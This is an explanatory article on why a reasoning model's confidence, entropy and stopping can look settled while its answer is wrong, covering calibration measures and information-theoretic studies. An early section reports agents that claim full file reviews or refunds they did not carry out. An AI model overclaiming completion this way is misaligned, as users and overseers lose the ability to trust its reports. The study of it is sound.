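# When a language model's reasoning seems complete but its answer is wrong

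## What it means for a reasoning model to be finished, certain and correct

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one word piece at a time, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. Writing out these steps improves results on mathematics, science and other problems that take several steps. It also gives the reader more to go by than the answer alone, because the reasoning comes to a close, often with some expression of confidence. The answer can still be wrong when the reasoning appears complete.

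Suppose a model is asked when a patient will take the last of ten tablets, if the patient takes the first at 8 a.m. on Monday and another every eight hours. The model writes that ten tablets at eight-hour intervals last 10 × 8 = 80 hours, or three days and eight hours, so the patient takes the last tablet on Thursday at 4 p.m. It stops there and gives its confidence as 95%. The right answer is Thursday at 8 a.m., because there are only nine eight-hour gaps between ten tablets, for a total of 72 hours.

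Several measurable features can make a reply like this look finished. They are completeness signals:

- **Stopping.** The model ends its reasoning and gives an answer when it could have gone on.
- **Low answer entropy.** Nearly all of the model's probability sits on one answer, in this case 4 p.m.
- **Stated confidence.** The reply includes a figure such as 95%, or a phrase such as "certainly".
- **Agreement across repeated runs.** In twenty fresh attempts at the problem, the model arrives at 4 p.m. eighteen times.
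- **A judgement that the evidence suffices.** The model treats the question, or the documents that came with it, as enough to settle the matter, and does not ask for more or decline to answer.
- **A report that the task is done.** This one matters most for agents, which are models that act through software tools and then describe what they did.

People sometimes speak of a model's "sense" of being finished. The word is fine as a name for measured behaviour of this kind, and it doesn't imply that the model has feelings. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines confidence purely by behaviour: a model is confident if it would probably give the same answer when asked again. By that definition, the tablet reply accurately expresses the model's confidence, even though its answer is off by eight hours.

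The last signal on the list can be checked in two ways. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compares the agent's claim with the state of the system it was working on. If an airline agent announces a $686 refund but the database has no record of one, that is a "false success". Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compare the claim with the log of the agent's actions, regardless of the quality of the work. They asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files that fitted comfortably within what each model can read at once. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or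 did not mention the gap.

### From question to answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the resulting text into a query (the question and any documents supplied), a reasoning trace and an answer. Many reasoning models write a special token to close the trace before they begin the answer. They predict this token the same way as any other, so the trace ends when the token becomes likely enough for the software to pick it.

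One pass through the network performs a fixed number of operations in sequence, however hard the question is, but each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a longer trace allows a longer computation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes reasoning as a search. The system starts from the question x and moves through states s₁, s₂ and so on, choosing each move based on its current state, and halts at the first state where a stopping condition H(x, sₜ) holds. In the paper's idealised version, the condition holds when the search has reached its goal. A trained model has only a learned tendency to stop, which depends on the question and the text already written. Because the model can't check its answer against the correct one, it can stop at a wrong answer as readily as at a right one.

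### Reading off an answer partway through

Researchers can find out which answer a model favours before it finishes reasoning. The simplest method is forced answering. In a typical version, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) cuts the trace after a given step, adds the token that closes the reasoning and then the opening words of an answer, and lets the model complete it. Repeating this after every step gives a series of answers, starting with the one the model produces with no reasoning.

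With multiple-choice questions, researchers don't need the model to generate an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut short the reasoning traces of two large open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They then prompted for a choice and took the model's scores for the letters A to D, rescaled to sum to one. *STEP* (2026) does much the same by adding the words "Final Answer:" to the cut text. For open answers, *Thought Anchors* (2025) makes the model answer 100 times after each sentence and counts how often each answer appears. The change in these counts from one sentence to the next shows how much that sentence changed the answers. Sentences that carried out a calculation changed them most.

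Another method, used by Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, is to cut the trace, sample many independent continuations and record the final answer of each. The result averages over the reasoning the model might still do, whereas forced answering shows what it would say with no further reasoning. The two can differ considerably. On forecasting questions, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that an answer forced at the outset matched the model's most common freely reasoned answer only 67% of the time. A claim that a model "had its answer" by some point in the trace therefore depends on the method used.

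Sampling can also miss unlikely answers. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of sixteen open-weight models, normally used 16 continuations per cut. An answer with a true probability of 2% would be missing from about 72% of such sets of 16, making the model look slightly more settled than it is.

### Answer entropy and token entropy

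Either method yields a probability for each possible final answer. Answer entropy condenses those probabilities into one number for how spread out they are. For a question q and the reasoning c written so far, it is

H(A | q, c) = −Σ p(a | q, c) · log p(a | q, c)

where the sum runs over all possible answers a. If one answer has all the probability, the entropy is zero. If two answers have half each, it is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). In the tablet problem, with 90% on 4 p.m. and 10% on 8 a.m., it is about 0.33.

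Swapping those percentages, so that the correct answer has 90%, leaves the entropy at 0.33, because the formula uses only the model's probabilities. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* illustrates this with a trace in which the answer 12 leads at first and 18 later overtakes it. From the entropy curve alone, a reader could tell how concentrated the probability is at each moment, but not that the leading answer had changed.

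Token entropy has the same form, but the sum runs over possible next tokens v:

H(next token | q, c) = −Σ p(v | q, c) · log p(v | q, c)

Token entropy and uncertainty about the final answer often differ. After "10 × 8 =" the next token is almost certainly "80", so token entropy is close to zero even if the final answer is still uncertain. Token entropy can also be high when the answer is no longer in doubt, for example when "So" and "Therefore" are about equally likely to begin the last sentence. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) plotted token entropy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and it fell in much the same way in right and wrong solutions. They therefore base their account on uncertainty about the answer, and call the state in which little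 of it remains "information sufficiency".

### Scoring confidence against correctness

To test whether a signal is worth trusting, a researcher needs a confidence score for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer is right. The score can come from the model's probabilities, from agreement across runs or from the model's own words. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used the stated confidence of eleven commercial and open models released in 2024 and 2025. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers prompted the models for a probability between 0 and 1 on every option and rescaled the figures that did not sum to one. Average confidence in the favoured answer was 88%, and 79% of the answers were right.

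Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that these kinds of confidence are not interchangeable, since a model's internal probabilities may match its accuracy when its stated percentages do not. They call a model calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p is correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from that ideal. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

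ECE = Σ (number in bin ÷ total) · |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each at 90% confidence, and 60 are right. All the answers fall in one bin, so the calibration error is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average over all answers of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

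Here are three ways of attaching confidence to the same 100 answers, 60 of them right:

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 to every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 to right answers, 0.85 to wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.0 |

The middle row, an example that Yona and colleagues also use, is perfectly calibrated but does not help find the 40 errors. The bottom row has the worst calibration error in the table, because the model gives 85% confidence to answers that are always wrong. Yet discarding every answer with confidence below 0.90 removes all the wrong answers and keeps all the right ones. The ability to rank right answers above wrong ones is called discrimination. It depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, raising every score by an equal amount does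 not change AUROC, a measure of discrimination.

The Brier score depends on both properties. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes the score's three components as calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The uncertainty component depends only on the share of right answers, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row. Miscalibration adds 0.09 to the score in the top row and 0.29 in the bottom row, but in the bottom row resolution subtracts 0.24 for separating right answers from wrong ones.

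The better measure depends on the use. Someone who acts on a stated "90%" needs calibration, while a program that sends doubtful answers for review needs only ranking and a threshold set on real data. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, a ranking measure, because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement across a handful of runs can take only a few values. Developers publish little on either property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

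### Coherent, valid and true

All of these measures rely on a prior judgment that the answer is right or wrong. An examiner can judge an answer by at least three standards, and the verdict depends on which one they use.

Coherence is the least demanding standard. Lee and Hockenmaier call a step coherent if the earlier steps supply what it presupposes. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing earlier introduced the 42. The tablet trace is coherent in this sense because every number in it comes from the question or the previous line. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a trace is coherent only if its steps contain no identifiable error. The tablet trace would presumably fail, because it multiplies by ten when there are nine gaps. Even under this definition, coherence does not guarantee a valid solution.

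The next standard is that the conclusion follows from the premises. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The tablet trace fails this standard because everything in the question can be true while "Thursday at 4 p.m." is false. A long trace can also fall short by leaving something out, even if none of its steps is false. In grading answers that combine several documents, *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) marks a trace as incomplete if it never states a premise the answer needs, even when the documents contain that premise.

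A valid answer can still be false. "Thursday at 8 a.m." follows from the question, but if the patient overslept and missed a dose, they took the last tablet at some other time. A valid argument whose premises are all true is sound, and only soundness guarantees a true conclusion. In a mathematics exercise, the premises are true by stipulation, so the valid answer is also the correct one. In a legal brief, the two may differ, because a conclusion can follow logically from a court decision that does not exist.

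A correct answer does not prove that the reasoning was valid. If the model had miscounted the tablets' span as 80 hours and then mistaken 80 hours for exactly three days, it would still have reached the correct answer, Thursday at 8 a.m. Such cases are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a test set in which the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning traces reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics.

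## Why growing certainty need not bring a model closer to the truth

Reasoning is often pictured as elimination, where each step rules out some possible answers until one remains. A model that reasons this way becomes just as certain when it rules out the right answer as when it rules out wrong ones, so its growing certainty can look like progress even when it has made a mistake.

Kim and colleagues express the elimination picture mathematically. They consider a model that works from the question alone, with no tools, searches or new observations. Such a model changes its probabilities just by writing. In their account, reasoning aims at information sufficiency, which means producing a text s that makes H(Y | s), the uncertainty about the target answer Y, as small as possible. The information gain of a step is the entropy before the step minus the entropy after it.

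### What low error requires

Kim and colleagues prove that reliable reasoning cannot do without information sufficiency. Under their Lemma 3.5, if the probability of error shrinks to zero as the reasoning continues, the uncertainty about the answer must shrink to zero too. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory that limits how much uncertainty can accompany a given error rate:

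H(Y | S) ≤ h(e) + e · log(n − 1)

Here S is the text, e is the probability that an answer chosen based on S is wrong, and n is the number of possible answers. The term h(e) = −e · log e − (1 − e) · log(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the choice was wrong. The other term covers the uncertainty about which of the other n − 1 answers is right if the choice was wrong.

For a question with four options, the uncertainty with no information is log 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If a method of choosing an answer errs 5% of the time, the inequality allows at most 0.25 nats of uncertainty, and at a 1% error rate it allows at most 0.07. Conversely, while 0.25 nats of uncertainty remain, any method of choosing will be wrong at least 5% of the time.

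The converse does not follow. Zero uncertainty means that the text determines the right answer, so some rule exists for deriving that answer from the text. The lemma does not guarantee that the model uses such a rule.

### Two quantities called entropy

The lemma also brings together two quantities that share a symbol. Kim and colleagues define uncertainty with the model's own probabilities, which makes it the answer entropy of the previous section. Fano's inequality, when e is the rate of real mistakes, concerns the right answer. Its entropy comes from the real joint distribution, that is, from how often each question, each text and each right answer occur together when the model works through many questions:

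H(Y | Q, C) = −Σ P(q, c, y) · log P(y | q, c)

Suppose a model always makes the mistake in the tablet problem, multiplying the number of tablets by the interval. Anyone who knows this can get the right answer from any of its traces by subtracting one interval. The trace therefore leaves no uncertainty about the right answer, and H(Y | Q, C) is zero. The model's answer entropy may also be close to zero. Yet the model gets every such question wrong, because it puts all its probability on the uncorrected total.

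A model can also be accurate without being certain. If it always gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a single wrong answer 0.4, and the software always picks the likelier one, the model never errs, but its answer entropy stays at 0.67 nats. Low error therefore requires low uncertainty about the truth, but not low answer entropy.

Some of the terms used here are easy to misread. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call a chain of thought "sufficient" if another model, reading only that text, has little uncertainty about the answer the first model gave. They want to know whether the visible reasoning accounts for that answer, so a trace that openly follows a misleading hint to a wrong answer can easily pass. "Entropy" also has several meanings, even among measures taken only from the model's output. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency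 Never Notices* (2026) distinguishes entropy over the tokens of one answer from entropy over a set of sampled answers, and reports that only the second was a stable guide to errors.

### Missing computation

A well-posed arithmetic problem determines its own answer, so the uncertainty about it is zero before the reasoning starts, and no later text can lower it. For example, "What is 487 × 236?" has one right answer, 114,932. More generally, processing data cannot increase the information it carries about anything else, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. Taken alone, this would suggest that working through an arithmetic problem achieves nothing.

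What the model lacks at the outset is computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to measure this. Ordinary information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They replace that observer with a predictive family V, a set of prediction rules that a limited observer is able to use. A rule f takes the evidence x and returns a probability for each possible y. The remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best rule in the family:

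H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f\[x\](y) over all rules f in V

Usable information, which they call predictive V-information, is the improvement that the evidence brings over having none:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no evidence) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this reduces to ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the remaining uncertainty is the same or greater.

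The main example is an intercepted message in code. An opponent with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the coded message carries as much ordinary information about the sender's plans as the plain text does. But it contains almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the code. Deciphering the message increases the usable information without adding any new facts.

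An observer that can add two numbers but cannot do long multiplication can predict little about the answer to 487 × 236 from the question alone. Once the text includes 487 × 200 = 97,400 and 487 × 36 = 17,532, the observer can add them to get 114,932. The partial products contain nothing that the question did not already determine, but they put it in a form the observer can use.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that processing makes existing information easier to use but creates none, so the inequality still holds for mutual information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) address the same puzzle more broadly. By the usual measures, deterministic steps add no meaningful information, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and the game-playing program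 AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from the rules of its games and a short learning algorithm. They argue that information depends on the observer. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator is predictable to someone who has the starting number and unlimited time, but looks random to anyone with neither.

Usable information therefore explains how writing out steps can help a model that receives no new evidence, but it does not guarantee that they will. The definition averages over the right answers and uses the best rule in the family, and Xu and colleagues require that the observer always be free to ignore the evidence, so usable information is never negative. A trained model is one fixed rule without that freedom, because whatever it has written affects its next prediction. After "10 × 8 = 80 hours", the best rule could discard the line or correct for it, while the model may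 build on it.

Kim and colleagues also assume that once step-by-step reasoning has taken a wrong turn, all the later steps together supply less information about the answer than is still missing. Suppose 0.69 nats of uncertainty remain and the following steps remove 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and so on, halving each time. They can never remove more than 0.40 in total, so at least 0.29 nats remain however long the model continues. By Lemma 3.5, its error rate then cannot fall to zero. To support this assumption, the researchers examined traces from the open-weight models Qwen2.5, Qwen3-8B-Base, Llama 3.1 and Mistral v0.3. After a wrong turn, the models tended to resort to brute-force substitution, drift into a different problem or repeat themselves.

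A well-posed sum already contains all the information needed to determine its answer, so the "missing" information in this argument makes better sense as information that a limited reader cannot yet extract. It also cannot be the model's own answer entropy, which may fall to zero as the model reasons toward a wrong answer. To avoid this problem, Kim and colleagues propose that the model put its doubts into words.

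### Entropy reduction and true-answer gain

To separate becoming more certain from becoming more correct, Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues, in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, define two quantities for each step k. Entropy reduction is the answer entropy before the step minus the answer entropy after it:

δₖ = H(A | q, text before step k) − H(A | q, text including step k)

This is the same as Kim and colleagues' information gain when the probabilities are the model's own. True-answer gain is the change in the log-probability of the valid answer, or of all valid answers together if there are several:

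Δ\*ₖ = log p(valid answer | q, text including step k) − log p(valid answer | q, text before step k)

Only the formula for true-answer gain includes validity. The tablet problem, used again here but with three candidate answers, shows how far the two can diverge. The model first assigns a probability of 0.40 to Thursday at 8 a.m. (the right answer), 0.35 to Thursday at 4 p.m. and 0.25 to midnight on Wednesday. The table shows three possible changes in these probabilities.

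| Change | 8 a.m. (right) | 4 p.m. | Midnight | Entropy before → after | Entropy reduction | True-answer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model miscounts the gaps | 0.40 → 0.02 | 0.35 → 0.97 | 0.25 → 0.01 | 1.08 → 0.15 | 0.93 | −3.00 |
| The model counts the gaps correctly | 0.40 → 0.97 | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.25 → 0.01 | 1.08 → 0.15 | 0.93 | +0.89 |
| The model starts to doubt its miscount | 0.02 → 0.40 | 0.97 → 0.35 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0.15 → 1.08 | −0.93 | +3.00 |

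The miscount reduces the right answer's probability to one twentieth of its former value, and log(1/20) is about −3.0. Yet entropy falls by exactly as much as it does when the model counts correctly. The bottom row shows the largest improvement in the table, but it would look like a setback if judged by entropy alone.

Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues prove the general point (their Proposition 1) with an even simpler case. A question has two possible answers, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. It then writes one of two equally likely tokens. After the first token, the right answer has a probability of 0.9, and after the second it has 0.1. Either way, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, so the model becomes more certain. The true-answer gain is +0.59 after the first token and −1.61 after the second, an average of −0.51.

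The average is negative partly because the logarithm penalises a fall in probability more heavily than it rewards an equal rise. The average probability of the right answer is 0.5 both before and after the token, so the model has in effect picked an answer at random and committed to it.

Researchers can estimate a model's answer probabilities partway through its reasoning by sampling many continuations from that point. An answer's probability before a step equals the average of its probabilities after every possible step, weighted by how likely each step is. If a model gets a question right in 30% of its attempts, the average probability of the right answer is therefore 30% at every point in the reasoning. Average answer entropy, however, can only fall or stay level as the text grows. By the end, about 30% of the traces have nearly all their probability on the right answer, and the other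 70% have it on wrong ones. Models therefore become certain whether they are usually right or usually wrong.

Forced answering does not have to follow this rule, because it cuts off the reasoning the model would still have done. The average probability of the right answer can then rise as the model writes, and this rise shows the benefit of working through a problem.

Statisticians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value equals its present one. A rational reasoner's beliefs should have this property, since anyone who can foresee that the evidence will raise a belief ought to raise it now. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the beliefs that models express behave this way. A separate judge model rated the belief expressed at the start and at the end of each response on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line relating the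 change in belief to the starting belief:

change in belief = β₁ · starting belief + β₀ + error

The slope β₁ measures how strongly a starting belief predicts the later change in that belief, and for a rational reasoner it should be zero. A slope of 0.1 would mean that a starting belief ten percentage points higher predicts one extra point of upward movement. The test covered forecasting questions, debates over contested opinions and decisions on academic papers, with models including GPT-4o and Llama 4. Positive slopes were widespread, so reasoning tended to entrench the opinion the response started with. Where real outcomes were available, more entrenchment was associated with less accurate forecasts.

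A model's beliefs can be false even when the slope is zero. The coin-toss model, for example, follows the martingale rule exactly, even though its reasoning adds no information.

### The assumption that connects certainty with truth

Answer entropy can track correctness if something else holds as well. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues call this extra condition the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption. It requires that, among steps that lower answer entropy, the average true-answer gain be positive:

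E\[Δ\*ₖ | δₖ > 0\] ≥ εₖ > 0

The average is taken over questions and the texts the model generates, and the condition must hold at every step number k at which entropy can fall. Individual steps may still mislead, because the condition applies only to the average. The assumption also allows filler and repetition, because it does not restrict steps that leave entropy unchanged or raise it.

The assumption is stronger than it may look. When the probabilities come from sampled continuations, the averaging rule above and the logarithm's heavier penalty for losses together mean that true-answer gain, averaged over all the steps a model might take, cannot be positive. So if the steps that lower entropy bring an average gain, as the assumption requires, the steps that leave the model no more certain must bring an average loss. A model that meets this condition therefore tends to move away from the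 right answer when its certainty does not grow, whereas the mistake in the miscounted tablets example came with a sharp rise in certainty.

Ordinary training can produce a model that meets this condition. A language model learns by adjusting its parameters to make the training text more probable. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues show that this amounts to bringing the model's distribution over questions, reasoning and answers closer to the one in the training data. In human writing, the early part of an argument usually narrows down its conclusion, so the reasoning so far and the answer that follows have positive mutual information, given the question. By their Theorem 1, if a model is close enough to the data, its own reasoning will also carry information about its own answer.

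The theorem doesn't show that the model gets closer to the truth, because the "answer" in the training data is whatever answer came next in the text. If a collection of worked solutions all multiplied ten tablets by eight hours and concluded "Thursday at 4 p.m.," the reasoning would predict the answer perfectly. A model that learned that collection perfectly would become steadily more certain of the wrong time as it reasoned.

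Training on worked solutions with correct answers connects certainty to truth, because the answer that the reasoning predicts is then also the right one. Rewarding a model for correct answers can strengthen this connection. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues do not derive their assumption from any training method, however, and they expect it to fail in models trained only on raw text, on questions unlike the training data, under deliberate attack and on problems too hard for the model. Testing it directly would have taken too much computation, because they would have had to estimate the average gain at every reasoning step. Instead, they measured the correlation between answer entropy and the improbability of the right answer within each trace. Across their sixteen open-weight models, the strength and even the direction of that correlation varied with training and difficulty.

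### Measuring progress towards a known answer

When the right answer is known, researchers can measure progress towards it directly. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) did this in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* by training a second model, the supervisor, to predict the right answer from the reasoning up to any given step. A step's information gain is the average rise in the log-probability that the supervisor gives to the right answer.

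In one experiment, Llama-3-8B received two whole numbers x and y below 100,000 and had to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. It got the first two steps right 80% and 98% of the time, but the final sum only 42% of the time. The measured gains for the three steps were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, correctly identifying the addition as the weak step. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from the partial reasoning whether the final answer would be right. Its average estimate was 0.24 at all three steps, so it did not show which step was weak. Llama's success depended largely on which numbers it received, and the classifier could base its estimate on those numbers because they were in the question.

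Since x and y already determine 3x + 2y, a reader with unlimited computing power would have gained no information from any step. The positive figures are better understood as measuring information that the supervisor, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, can use.

Ton and colleagues also prove that the true average gain can never be negative. This is compatible with Proposition 1 because the two results use different probabilities. Proposition 1 concerns the reasoning model's own probabilities, which a bad step can push in the wrong direction. Theirs concerns an ideal reader who knows exactly how each text relates to the right answer. If such a reader knew that a token was no better than a coin toss, it would keep its estimate the same, and the gain would be zero.

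A trained supervisor only approximates the ideal reader, so its judgements are rough. Ton and colleagues tried the method on solutions to competition mathematics problems by a version of GPT-4, in which people had marked each step as good, bad or neutral. The average gain was 0.168 for good steps, 0.058 for bad steps and −0.011 for neutral steps, so even the bad steps appeared to bring some progress. On an equal mix of good and bad steps, the method sorted 74% correctly, compared with 69% for the classifier.

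*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used a similar formula but a different target. It measured how much each step helped a trained language model predict the answer the reasoning reached, right or wrong. This measure needs no answer key and is good at exposing padding. In tests, 73% of human-written reasoning chains showed a positive gain at every step, compared with 35% to 39% of chains into which the researchers had inserted repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant sentences. *RECEVAL* scored correctness separately, using a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, and did not treat the gain as evidence of truth.

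Measuring progress towards the right answer requires knowing that answer, and someone who puts a new question to a model usually doesn't. A supervisor trained on old questions will still return probabilities for a new one, but those are another model's predictions and may favour a wrong answer. Using the reasoning model's own answer as the target avoids the need for the right answer, but it can count a step towards a wrong answer as progress. In the miscounted tablet problem, one step raises the model's probability for 4 p.m., the wrong answer it goes on to give, from 0.35 to 0.97. That is a gain of 1.02 in log probability, but measured against the right answer, the same step loses 3.00.

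## How well entropy, stated confidence and repeated answers predict correctness

Researchers can use questions with known answers to check how well a model's own signals separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If a signal does this reliably, people can also use it on questions whose answers they don't know. Most of the detailed measurements come from open-weight models, since outsiders can read these models' probabilities and internal states.

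### Answer entropy along a trace

Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tested whether a model gets closer to the right answer as its answer entropy falls. Their alignment coefficient is the correlation between answer entropy and how improbable the right answer is along a trace. It is near 1 if the right answer becomes more likely whenever entropy falls, and near −1 if it becomes less likely.

The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), SVAMP (short arithmetic problems with varied wording), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and the algebra part of MATH (competition problems). The table gives the average coefficient for seven of the sixteen models. Base models have only learned to continue raw text, while instruction-tuned models have also learned from examples of good answers. The distilled model learned from reasoning traces written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

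| Model | Training | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | −0.32 | 0.34 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Base | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
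| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | Distilled | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

The sixteen models include six pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned version had the higher coefficient in 23 of the 24 comparisons across these pairs and the four tests. Some base models also had high coefficients, although the researchers had expected training on raw text to leave certainty and correctness unconnected. The two Qwen2.5 base models had coefficients of 0.68 and 0.78 on GSM8K.

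The coefficient partly reflects how often a model is right. If only two answers are possible, entropy rises with the improbability of the right answer when the right answer is more likely, and falls with it when the wrong answer is more likely. So a model that gets most questions right will tend to have a positive coefficient, and one that gets most of them wrong will tend to have a negative one. This may explain much of the improvement with training, as well as the low scores on MATH, which was too hard for many of the smaller models.

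The distilled model's −0.77 on MATH may also be partly due to the experiment's 600-token response limit. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded an average of about 4,100 tokens for a 7B distilled DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues counted every response without a readable answer as the same "null" answer. If most continuations from an early cut hit the limit, they would therefore appear to agree, giving low entropy. As more of them finished, entropy would rise along with the probability of the right answer, which produces a negative coefficient. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the model's coefficient on GSM8K was high even though its responses on that benchmark also averaged over 600 tokens in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

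### The size and shape of the fall

Computing the alignment coefficient requires knowing the correct answer. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested whether the entropy curve alone could predict correctness. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated one reasoning trace for each of 300 GSM8K problems. After every step, Zhao sampled five short completions and computed the entropy of their answers.

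The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict correctness. Its correlation with being right was −0.06, indistinguishable from zero, and entropy fell slightly further in wrong traces (0.68 nats on average) than in right ones (0.59). One likely reason is that the total depends on the entropy at the first step. Entropy can't fall if the model is sure of an easy answer from the start, and it can fall a lot when a model that begins with five different answers settles on a wrong one.

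The shape of the curve was more informative. Zhao called a trace monotone if its entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. Monotone traces reached the right answer 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the others. A trace also counts as monotone if its entropy stays level, even at zero throughout, although Zhao describes monotone traces as falling at every step. Easy questions may therefore account for part of the difference. But the difference remained when Zhao controlled for question length, trace length and agreement among three separate attempts, which are rough measures of difficulty.

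Even so, 69 of the 221 monotone traces, or 31%, ended in a wrong answer. Zhao also ran the test on larger sets of problems and on a second model:

| Model and test | Monotone traces right | Other traces right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K, 300 problems | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K, all 1,319 problems | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 63.7% | 30.4% |
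| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, GSM8K, 300 problems | 72.3% | 37.6% |

The gap has the same direction in every row, but its size is less certain. Qwen2.5 answered 63% of the 300 problems correctly and about 90% of the full set. That difference is too large to be chance, so the two runs probably differed in more than the number of problems. In a separate check with three random seeds, the gap ranged from 5 to 14 percentage points.

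Accuracy on MATH-500 also fell as the number of rises increased, from 64% with none to 43% with one and 24% with two. The size of the rises made no difference.

To compare monotonicity with simpler signals, Zhao used each one to choose which 73.7% of the 300 answers to keep. Of the answers kept, 68.8% were right using monotonicity, 65.6% using the shortest traces and 65.2% using the lowest entropy at the last step. Agreement among three complete attempts did slightly better than all of these, at 70.6%, and used fewer tokens, about 830 per problem compared with Zhao's estimate of 1,500 for the entropy method.

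### Why token entropy gives a different picture

Two other groups report that right and wrong traces do differ in how far their entropy falls or in its final value. They measured token entropy, the uncertainty about the next word piece, whereas Zhao measured uncertainty about the final answer.

Jiang and colleagues compared right and wrong responses to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American competition for school students. They averaged the entropy curves over 16 random samples of responses and found that entropy fell more sharply in right responses. But the comparison pools all the problems, and right responses come disproportionately from the easier ones. Jiang and colleagues present the difference as curves and do not measure how well it predicts whether a single answer is right.

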